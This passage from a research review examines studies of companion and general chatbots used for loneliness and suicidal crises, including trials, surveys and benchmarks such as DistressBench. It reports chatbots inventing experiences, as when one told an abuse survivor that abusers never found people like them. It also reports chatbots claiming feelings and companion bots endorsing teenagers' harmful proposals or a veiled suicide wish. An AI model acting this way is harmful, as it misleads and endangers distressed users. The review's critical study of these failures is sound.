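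Kim and colleagues take these results as a sign that vulnerable adolescents find relational chatbots especially appealing. But the adolescents who preferred the relational style were about average in anxiety, while those who preferred the transparent style were unusually calm. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so a few of them could have affected the group's averages considerably. It would be just as accurate to say that a small group of calm adolescents with good family relationships preferred the transparent chatbot.

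Most adolescents in the experiment preferred the relational chatbot, whatever their circumstances. They were reading about someone else's bad day at school, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what a distressed adolescent would choose to talk to, or for how long.

### Who uses chatbots for company

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters and can create their own. They measured isolation by asking participants how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters.

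In the study, people with fewer such contacts were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for company and more willing to confide in them. But they did not use them more intensively overall, as measured by a scale that combined time spent, the number of chatbots used and how much the chatbots mattered in daily life.

Even the difference in purpose was small. The number of close contacts, age, gender and other background characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether companionship was someone's main reason for using the service. Everyone in the sample was already a user, so the study can't show whether isolated people are more likely to start. The Israeli survey of general-purpose AI users, where severely distressed users were more likely to have sought emotional support, is more relevant to that question.

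Asking people for their main reason for using a chatbot also misses many who see it as a companion. Only 11.8% of participants chose company as their main reason, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion". In chat histories donated by 237 participants, 60.8% of the conversations in which people revealed the most about themselves involved emotional distress, and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Some of this may be role-play, but a service that people use mainly for entertainment evidently also receives messages from people in serious trouble.

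People who used the chatbots mainly for company had lower well-being than others who used them just as intensively. This correlation can't show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or follows from it. A woman who has just separated from her partner may start talking to a chatbot every evening because she is lonely, while another may become lonely because she talks to a chatbot every evening instead of seeing friends. In a single survey, the two women would give the same answers. A third factor, such as an illness that keeps someone at home, could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and relationship status, but this removes only the differences they measured.

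*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being. But people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to be heavier users a year later. At that point, heavier users spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being. The proposed link between chatbot use and less in-person contact therefore has the same problem as the original correlation, because people who see few others may turn to chatbots as a result. The people who returned for the second survey were also atypical, with less intensive chatbot use and lower well-being at the start.

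*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The results suggest that lonely people seek company from chatbots and that doing so may make them lonelier over time.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned some ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks. Their experiment is much better evidence that AI use affects loneliness. It is imperfect because about 26% of the one-day comparison group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and because most participants used AI for productivity rather than company.

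Zhao and colleagues also found that the break reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but daily hours of use made no difference. Time spent may therefore be a poor guide to who is most affected, although people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

### Whether the same use affects vulnerable people more

Stanford HAI's summary of the university's Character.AI survey, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), treats a difference in use as evidence of a difference in effect. The paper does not support this inference. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people with few close contacts, and found no clear difference.

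They also concluded from a further test that any difference was negligible, but the evidence doesn't support that either. Their estimate of the difference was 0.07, with a plausible range from −0.14 to 0.28. That range includes differences large enough to matter. For comparison, the link between the number of close contacts and well-being was 0.49.

The summary also links intense use among people with small social networks to poor well-being, but in the paper, more intense use was associated with higher well-being, and more strongly so in this group. This doesn't mean heavy use is good for isolated people, since the intensity scale includes feelings such as pride in using the chatbots, which happier people may report more often. But it is a reason not to cite the survey as evidence that chatbots harm isolated people most.

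Two randomised trials provide more direct evidence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the games group said they had kept playing.

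The researchers divided the 78 people who had completed the chatbot condition into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. They used five measures: mental health conditions, social health, loneliness, self-esteem and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). The more vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their social lives (p = 0.40).

The measure of impact has two weaknesses, however. Participants judged how much the chatbot had affected their own relationships, and people may not notice that they are gradually seeing less of their friends. The researchers also scored only how far each answer was from neutral, so help and harm counted the same. If the chatbot had helped the less vulnerable people and harmed the more vulnerable ones to the same degree, the two groups would have had the same score.

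Lonelier participants were no more likely to see human qualities in Replika, contrary to the theory that loneliness encourages anthropomorphism. But people who said at the start that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now" anthropomorphised it more. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that it affected their relationships more, usually for the better. A person's needs at a particular moment, for instance in a crisis, may therefore matter more than how lonely they generally are.

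The second trial was much larger. For Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- text
- a neutral, professional voice
- an engaging, more emotionally expressive voice

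They also randomly assigned participants to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups in all.

Across the groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is another correlation.

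At typical levels of use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. These advantages faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text and showed more signs of compulsive use.

These comparisons adjust for time spent, which is a problem because time spent depended partly on the assigned version. Users averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore compares people who are not similar. For example, it matches a text user who spent six minutes a day, and was keener than most text users, with a typical user of the engaging voice.

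Conversations on assigned personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than free conversation did. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance, but they compared them with political debate rather than free conversation. People who can talk about anything may raise their own troubles, which could make free conversation more absorbing than an assigned question about gratitude.

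Fang and colleagues also looked for starting characteristics that predicted worse outcomes:

| Starting characteristic | Outcome after four weeks |
|---|---|
| Stronger tendency to become attached to others | Lonelier |
| Tendency to avoid one's own emotions | Lonelier |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | More dependent on the chatbot, more compulsive use |
| Older age | More dependent on the chatbot |
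| Being a woman | Socialised less than men |

People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were also lonelier and more dependent at the end.

The researchers describe these results as exploratory. The results also show which users did worse, but not whether the chatbot affected those users more. People who avoid their emotions might have become lonelier over those four weeks even without a chatbot. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of people with the same tendency who didn't use one.

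The trial could test whether the difference in effect between versions depended on users' starting characteristics. People who were already more dependent on the chatbot ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. This is some evidence against the idea that a more human-like design is always worse for susceptible people. But the researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when the assigned version could already have affected it.

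### Why a trial can miss a difference between groups

A trial can be large enough to detect an average effect but much too small to detect a difference in that effect between vulnerable people and others. Suppose 400 people use a warm chatbot, 400 use a cold one, and one in five of the 800 is vulnerable. The warm chatbot raises dependence by 8 points among vulnerable people and by 3 points among the rest, on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. The average effect is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 points.

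| | People using each chatbot | True effect (points) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 4 | ±2.8 |
| Vulnerable people | 80 | 8 | ±6.2 |
| Other people | 320 | 3 | ±3.1 |
| Difference between the two groups | | 5 | ±6.9 |

The trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of 4 points, which is larger than its margin of error. It would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between the groups, even though the effect on vulnerable people is more than twice the effect on others. This difference is smaller than its margin of error, which combines the uncertainty about both groups. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take about 3,100 participants.

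The problem is far worse for rarer groups. If 2% of the 800 participants were in a crisis, only eight would use each chatbot. The margin of error for the difference between them and everyone else would be about 20 points, so the trial would detect only a very large difference.

By the same kind of calculation, Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of 31 people with 47 could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI changed loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The p-value of 0.40 is therefore weak evidence that vulnerable people are affected no more than others.

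Trials of chatbots designed to help people have had similar results. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot that challenged unhelpful beliefs. None of the characteristics that the researchers had planned to examine, including attachment anxiety, significantly changed how much the chatbot helped. For initial distress, the estimate was −0.17 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with no difference but also with one twice as large.

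*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a well-being app at several universities. Loneliness fell faster over the semester among students who used the app than among those who didn't. After correction for multiple comparisons, the benefit did not vary significantly with students' mental health at the start.

Such corrections make real differences even harder to find, but without them researchers would find many that aren't real. Testing 20 characteristics against four outcomes takes 80 tests, and about four would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance if there were no real differences. In the breakup trial, the chatbot seemed to help men and younger people more, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance. The same caution applies to the characteristics listed in Fang and colleagues' trial.

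A better approach is to recruit vulnerable people deliberately. In the example above, about 200 vulnerable participants would be enough to detect the 8-point effect on them, but not to show that it was larger than the effect on others. Sample size is therefore not the main obstacle to a trial among lonely or anxious people. For suicidal people, the obstacle is ethical, because researchers could not assign them to a chatbot suspected of being harmful.

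## People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis

Many people who have used a chatbot in a crisis say that it helped, and some say that it saved their lives. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults and interviewed 16 mental health experts, including six clinicians.

### Who took part and what they described

The researchers recruited the 53 respondents in May and June 2025 through Mental Health America, a non-profit organisation, and paid each $50 to describe their most memorable use of a chatbot in a crisis. About 70% were 35 or younger, and a third had a household income below $30,000. Two-thirds had used ChatGPT.

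| | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **What set off the crisis** | |
| Trouble or loss in a relationship | 40% |
| Worsening of a mental health condition | 28% |
| Feeling overwhelmed by life in general | 25% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 8% |
| **Why they chose a chatbot** | |
| Fear of being judged | 33% |
| No professional or peer available | 32% |
| Fear of burdening someone | 26% |
| **What they did afterwards** | |
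| Tried a coping technique the chatbot suggested | 22% |
| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Called a helpline | 0% |

People having trouble in a relationship often could not turn to the person they would normally have asked for help. One respondent's only support was a boyfriend, who was also the problem. Another lived in a homophobic area and had just fought with their family, who didn't know the respondent was LGBTQ.

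The 8% with active suicidal thoughts were only four people, so the study is much better evidence about acute distress in general than about suicidal crises.

### Why they chose a chatbot

Some respondents turned to a chatbot partly because they needed help when their regular therapist wasn't working. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m. But helplines are open all night too, and 53% of respondents had never tried one. One person said they used ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort".

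Cost is harder to assess. The researchers name it as a barrier in their conclusion, and many respondents had low incomes, but it was not among the main reasons people gave for choosing a chatbot.

The strongest argument for using chatbots in a crisis is that many of these people might otherwise have told nobody. About half of American adults who need mental health services receive no treatment. Someone who is awake at 2 a.m., ashamed and afraid of waking a friend, may have only a chatbot to talk to. Ajmani and colleagues see turning to a chatbot as a way of seeking help, and therefore as a hopeful sign. Many respondents mainly wanted to let their feelings out, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation.

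The respondents' next steps were also encouraging. About 60% took a step that the researchers consider helpful in a crisis, and 38% contacted another person. One respondent called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" because it had calmed them enough to phone their therapist in the morning.

However, someone with a regular therapist might have phoned in the morning anyway, and the study had no comparison group. To protect people's privacy, the researchers did not ask for transcripts, so they relied on respondents' memories. People who had a bad experience may also have been less likely to volunteer, and the study could not include anyone who had died.

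### Leading people towards human help

None of the 53 respondents called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One became frustrated by the repeated suggestion and went to sleep. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many people in a crisis aren't ready to call a number they're given, and they cite similar findings about helpline notices in search engines.

The researchers' own survey is weak evidence about suicidal users. Even if half of all suicidal users called a helpline, a group of four would include no callers about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Helplines reduce immediate risk for people who call, so the researchers want chatbots to keep offering the number but also do more.

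The researchers' proposal draws on a psychological model in which people contemplate a change, then prepare for it, then act. A person who writes to a chatbot in a crisis is often still contemplating. One clinician told the researchers that people may be considering both suicide and getting help at the same time. The researchers think a good response makes the user more ready to take a helpful step and less likely to take a harmful one.

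The chatbot could help the user think of one person who might be supportive, work out what to say to them and rehearse the conversation. If the user is too upset to do this yet, it could suggest a breathing exercise. One respondent had used ChatGPT to write a message ending a painful friendship, and a chatbot could also help someone write to a friend for support.

The researchers have not tested these "bridge conversations", and they accept that the approach may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate help. To prevent chatbots from replacing human support, they want chatbots to detect when a user repeatedly describes crises or keeps avoiding other people. Detecting such a pattern over several weeks requires keeping some record of it, which conflicts with the researchers' privacy recommendation that companies store as little crisis data as possible.

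### Confiding in something that is not a person

Some respondents chose a chatbot because it was not human. One wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". A chatbot is always available, seems not to judge and can't be worn out by someone else's troubles. Ajmani and colleagues call such qualities "machine strengths" and argue that developers should build on them instead of assuming that a more human-like chatbot is better. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found that people on Reddit valued the same qualities, along with anonymity.

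Human-likeness may not build trust if people confide in a chatbot because nobody is on the other end. A chatbot that claims to be worried or hurt could bring back the feeling they were trying to escape. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that users who believe a chatbot has emotional needs can develop a false sense of obligation towards it.

People in a crisis often exaggerate how much of a burden they are to others. They can confide in a chatbot without that fear, but they might learn more from telling a friend and finding that the friend is glad they did. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) also point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that because chatbots have no real needs, their users miss the benefits of supporting someone in return. That could matter a great deal to a person who feels useless.

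### How trust develops

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied how people come to trust a chatbot over time, which a single crisis can't show. Their 24 participants were adults, mostly young and living in the UK, who used general-purpose or companion chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in a diary after these conversations, and the researchers then interviewed them. The team collected 92 diary entries and 75 chat transcripts.

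Seventeen of the 24 participants felt safer with a chatbot than with people, because it wouldn't judge them or pass on what they said. This fits the idea that chatbots have some strengths because they are machines, but several participants also said that using one felt like talking to a friend. Twenty-two described chatbots in human terms, machine terms or a mixture of both. Nearly half described using a chatbot habitually or feeling emotionally close to it.

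The transcripts help to explain this closeness. The chatbots' messages averaged 266 words, almost as long as the AI's replies in the persuasion contests, while users' messages averaged 38. Volpato and colleagues describe the chatbots' language as personal, positive and persuasive:

- **Personal:** the chatbots asked about people's lives, reflected their feelings back to them and picked up their way of speaking. In 42 of the 75 conversations, a personal question came within the chatbot's first three messages.
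- **Positive:** they praised and reassured users, and told them that their feelings were normal.
- **Persuasive:** they gave advice confidently and reminded people that they were always available. Some claimed to have feelings, and one wrote, "I feel this in my bones".

This language could be dangerous. In one conversation, a participant said they had cut off contact with an abusive relative and were afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in the same situation and that their abusers had not found or harassed any of them. It had no such experience, and believing its claim could have led someone to take fewer precautions.

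Volpato and colleagues suggest that such language builds trust but makes it harder for people to remember that they are talking to a machine. The claim about trust fits what participants said about valuing personal advice and reassurance. The claim about forgetting is less certain, because participants could usually explain in interviews how a chatbot differed from a person, and 21 of them stressed that they controlled the conversation. One said that a chatbot could come to feel like a best friend but didn't really understand.

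People may find this harder to keep in mind when they are upset. Volpato's study had no group using a plainer chatbot, so Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial remains better evidence that a warm manner changes how people see a chatbot. Volpato's team also excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health. Several participants thought people with severe depression or thoughts of self-harm should not rely on chatbots.

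The two studies suggest that people like to feel heard by a chatbot, but also like knowing that nobody will judge them or suffer on their behalf. A developer could keep the attentive language and remove the claims of feelings and experience, as in the transparent chatbot that Kim and colleagues showed to adolescents. Neither study tested whether people in a crisis would confide in such a chatbot as readily.

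### Thirty students who said Replika stopped a suicide attempt

In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024).

Nobody asked the students about this directly, so their answers are more convincing than if they had simply agreed with a question. It also means 3% could be too low, because others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

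The 30 students were more likely than the others to report depression (23% compared with 6%) and to see Replika as human-like. Its human-likeness may have helped them confide in it, but people may also come to see a chatbot as more human after it has helped them through a crisis. Of the 30, 37% said that Replika had encouraged their contact with other people, 13% said that it had replaced that contact, and half didn't mention either.

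The survey can't show how many lives Replika saved on balance. Suppose a chatbot prevents 30 deaths and contributes to ten. A later survey of its users could include all 30 people it saved but none of the ten who died. Since the Replika survey, families have blamed chatbots for several deaths. The researchers also left out anyone who had used Replika for a month or less, so they missed people who quickly gave up on it, perhaps after a bad experience.

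Even the 30 students could not know for certain what would have happened without Replika. Suicidal crises often pass, and some of them might have survived anyway. But it would be wrong to dismiss their accounts, since they know far better than a researcher how close they came to suicide.

Replika also differed from today's general-purpose chatbots. Clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic conversations, and the app immediately referred users who mentioned suicide, depression or abuse to human services. Some of the benefit may have come from these features.

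### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. They recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

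Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms improved significantly among the 106 people who used Therabot. Participants said they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional. This is good evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with a diagnosed illness, at least compared with waiting for help. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT or companion chatbots, because they aren't designed as treatments.

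In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a therapy chatbot app called ChatMind, to ChatGPT or to no intervention, and analysed the results for 147 adults. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

The table shows how much, in standard deviations, each group's scores changed compared with those of people who had no intervention. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

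| Outcome | Therapy app | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9 questionnaire) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| Depression (ODSIS questionnaire) | −0.25 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Anxiety | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.27 (not significant) |
| Well-being | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |

The therapy app did not clearly do better than ChatGPT on any measure. A general-purpose chatbot may work about as well for mild problems, but with only 44 people using the app and 60 using ChatGPT, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. Only 39% of the app group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, which may also have weakened the app's results.

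These benefits seem to conflict with the large UK advice trial, in which talking to a chatbot about personal problems did no more for well-being than talking to it about hobbies. The comparison groups may explain the difference. The UK comparison group also talked to a chatbot, while Kuta's team told its control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help. The people in Kuta's other groups may therefore have benefited partly from a regular activity or from expecting to feel better.

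Other trials show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, which combines many trials, found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.28 standard deviations compared with passive control groups, such as waiting lists, and by 0.18 compared with groups that did something else. The difference was not statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 on average but had almost no effect on anxiety.

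These trials provide little evidence about people in a crisis. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress, and their therapy app directed users who mentioned self-harm to helplines. These precautions are sensible, but because of them the results often leave out the people with the most to gain or lose.

### What the person would otherwise have done

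Whether a chatbot helps someone in a crisis depends on what that person would have done without it. Even a mediocre chatbot may help someone who would otherwise have lain awake alone, but a person who would have phoned their sister may be worse off talking to a chatbot, even a good one.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a chatbot lowers distress by 4 points, talking to a friend lowers it by 6 and being alone lowers it by 1. If 80% of users would otherwise have been alone and 20% would have talked to a friend, the chatbot's average benefit is:

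0.8 × (4 − 1) + 0.2 × (4 − 6) = 2 points

If only 30% would have been alone, the same chatbot makes people worse off on average:

0.3 × (4 − 1) + 0.7 × (4 − 6) = −0.5 points

The chatbot is equally good in both cases, and its users might be equally satisfied. In this example, it does more good than harm only if more than 40% of users would otherwise have been alone. A chatbot that persuaded users to call a friend if they had one could help both groups.

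It is unknown how many people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis have no one else to turn to. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, about a third of respondents said that they had no professional or peer to turn to at the time. Only 7.5% had never turned to friends in a crisis, so most of them probably had someone they could have called. But people who have friends may still be unwilling to wake them, especially if they are afraid of being a burden.

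Trials can get closer to an answer by comparing chatbots with realistic alternatives. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (2025) is a small example. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2025) describes another trial, which compared a chatbot called Friend with psychotherapy three times a week in 104 women with anxiety disorders who lived in active war zones. That is a demanding comparison, since few people in a war zone can see a therapist so often. A chatbot could do worse than regular therapy and still be much better than anything else available.

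It is unclear how far this trial's results apply to generative chatbots. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian chatbot, also called Friend, that launched on Telegram on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion and has reached more than 100,000 people. It uses a fixed decision tree, not AI, to offer exercises and advice. The trial describes its Friend as AI-powered, so the two may be different programs.

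Researchers could compare two seemingly safe responses to people at risk of suicide. A chatbot could give some users a helpline number and give others the same number along with help contacting someone they trust. The researchers could ask both groups, a day and a week later, whether they had spoken to anyone. Ajmani and colleagues cite a 2023 randomized experiment on social media that tested a brief intervention to get more people to use crisis services. The chatbot trial would show which response works better, but not what people would have done without a chatbot.

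Service outages could help answer that question. If calls to helplines rise when a popular chatbot stops working, some people have probably been using it in place of a helpline. If calls stay the same, its users may have turned to friends or to nobody, and researchers could survey them soon after the outage to find out which. The results would need careful interpretation, because an outage can itself upset people who are attached to a chatbot.

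None of these methods would capture enough deaths to show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. To find out, researchers would need to compare the chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar people who survived a crisis. They would need families or chatbot companies to share private conversations, and they would need to know who in each group had no one else to talk to.

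## Tests of how chatbots answer people at risk of suicide

Nobody knows how many suicides chatbots prevent or contribute to, but researchers can test how chatbots reply to someone at risk. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME, reported on research showing that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to help. The research appears to be *DistressBench*, in which Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

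### Recognising distress and referring people to help

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they also listed about ten things a good reply should do, starting from an AI draft that they largely rewrote. They weighted each item from 1 to 20. Three AI models then judged by majority vote which items each reply met.

score = weight of the items met ÷ weight of all items

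Suppose a list gives 10 points for recognising the danger, 8 for naming a suitable crisis service and 2 for avoiding blame. A reply that does everything except name a service scores 12 out of 20, or 60%.

The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The table shows how often models met each kind of item.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
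| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were good at avoiding harm but worse at taking useful steps. Several met more than 85% of the items on compassion but fewer than half of those on calming the situation, so a warm tone does not guarantee that a chatbot is handling a crisis well.

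In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply left out at least one recommended step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service. This figure, the most widely reported, ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the weakest.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations. In 94.5% of them, the model had at some point encouraged the user to contact a person or service, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. In the other 5.5%, it offered no route to human help. If that sample is typical, the model offered none in about 2% of the conversations where it recognised the crisis (0.353 × 0.055). *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) wrongly described the finding as a third of users getting no referral. Although 2% is far less alarming than 35%, it could still be thousands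 of people a week at the scale of ChatGPT.

Some of the missing referrals may not have been mistakes. The researchers showed each model its own reply next to one that included the missing step, and the models usually chose their own. When the missing step was a referral, 39% of the models' explanations contained an argument for leaving it out. None of the respondents in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues had called a helpline, even after repeated suggestions. DistressBench measures whether a reply contains a referral, but not whether anyone would act on it.

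Another problem is that longer replies tended to score higher. The top-scoring model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and it fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a service or making a safety plan takes words, but someone in acute distress may not read such a long reply.

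The AI judges agreed with clinicians on individual items slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other. But when clinicians said whether they would send a reply, they agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. A high score therefore shows that a reply contains what clinicians asked for, but not that it helps. Users' reports also vary. Most of Ajmani's respondents were satisfied, but *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed people seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic and found that 82 of the 121 who had used a chatbot in a crisis considered it unhelpful.

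DistressBench did not include users who seemed well, so it can't show whether distress makes a chatbot's answers worse. The models it tested scored only slightly higher as the danger grew, averaging 70.0% when users were planning to harm themselves and 71.9% when users were already acting on those plans.

### What a single message can test

The simplest tests send a chatbot one message and score the reply. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026) collected 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets and sent each one three times to each of five models. An AI judge rated the 30,660 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

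GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so considerably more often. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic answers. GPT-4o mini also rated the replies, but it placed its own among the worse ones, so bias towards its own replies is unlikely to explain the ranking. Its ratings were within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts.

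When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Experts disagreed much less about suicidal messages, so disagreement is a bigger problem for tests of general distress than for tests of suicide risk.

### Consumer apps and programming interfaces

The same model can answer differently depending on how a user reaches it. Most people use the app or website of the company that made the model. Other companies, including developers of mental health chatbots, educational tools and video games, connect their products to the model through a programming interface.

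In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues compared chatbots' replies through application programming interfaces (APIs) and consumer apps (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the API and 100 times through the app, and checked whether each of the 30,000 replies answered the question directly. The chatbots answered directly in 77.4% of replies through the APIs and 62.2% through the apps.

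The difference matters most for the six questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer. The figures below are the percentages of direct answers to those questions, calculated from the published results.

| Chatbot | Programming interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| Grok | 43.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama | 16.7 | 0.2 |
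| All five | 24.8 | 4.6 |

A company can add protections to its own app, including hidden instructions, filters that block certain messages and ready-made crisis replies. The researchers used no instructions or extra filters through the interface, so the replies were closer to what training alone had produced. Other companies' products probably fall in between, depending on what their developers add. A small company may lack both the clinical knowledge and the money to add much.

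ChatGPT was an exception because it gave more direct answers in the app, but 25 of the 35 came from a single question. Outsiders can't easily find out why it differed, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic and xAI, does not publish its app's hidden instructions.

How directly a chatbot answers is not a reliable measure of safety. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok gave direct advice all 100 times through the interface and never through the app. The app's protections apparently also stopped it from helping people who asked for advice, although an indirect reply might still have mentioned a crisis service.

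Rein and colleagues also tested their 25 models through a programming interface, with only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. The models might therefore score differently in the companies' own apps.

### Companion chatbots

Some evidence suggests that companion chatbots have weaker protections than general-purpose ones. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* examined 25 chatbots and found that all ten general-purpose ones had a content policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companions. However, having a policy does not guarantee good replies.

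In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as troubled teenagers and put six harmful proposals to each of ten chatbots. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight therapy chatbots endorsed 25%. This comparison is weak because the test included only two companion chatbots. All ten chatbots responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide, but three supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", a veiled reference to suicide. This difference between responses to explicit and veiled statements is consistent with the results of Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues.

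In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations, using 145 transcripts donated by users of Character.AI and Replika and 386 from a study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. They used an AI model to sort users' messages into types, such as inner distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven kinds. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each type of message.

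When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to give advice or practical support, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika tended to ask questions and offer care. Character.AI had no dominant approach, probably because its users create many different characters.

Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When their distress was internal, it increasingly set limits or referred them elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. More referrals could be an improvement, but a chatbot that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to learn that a user is suicidal.

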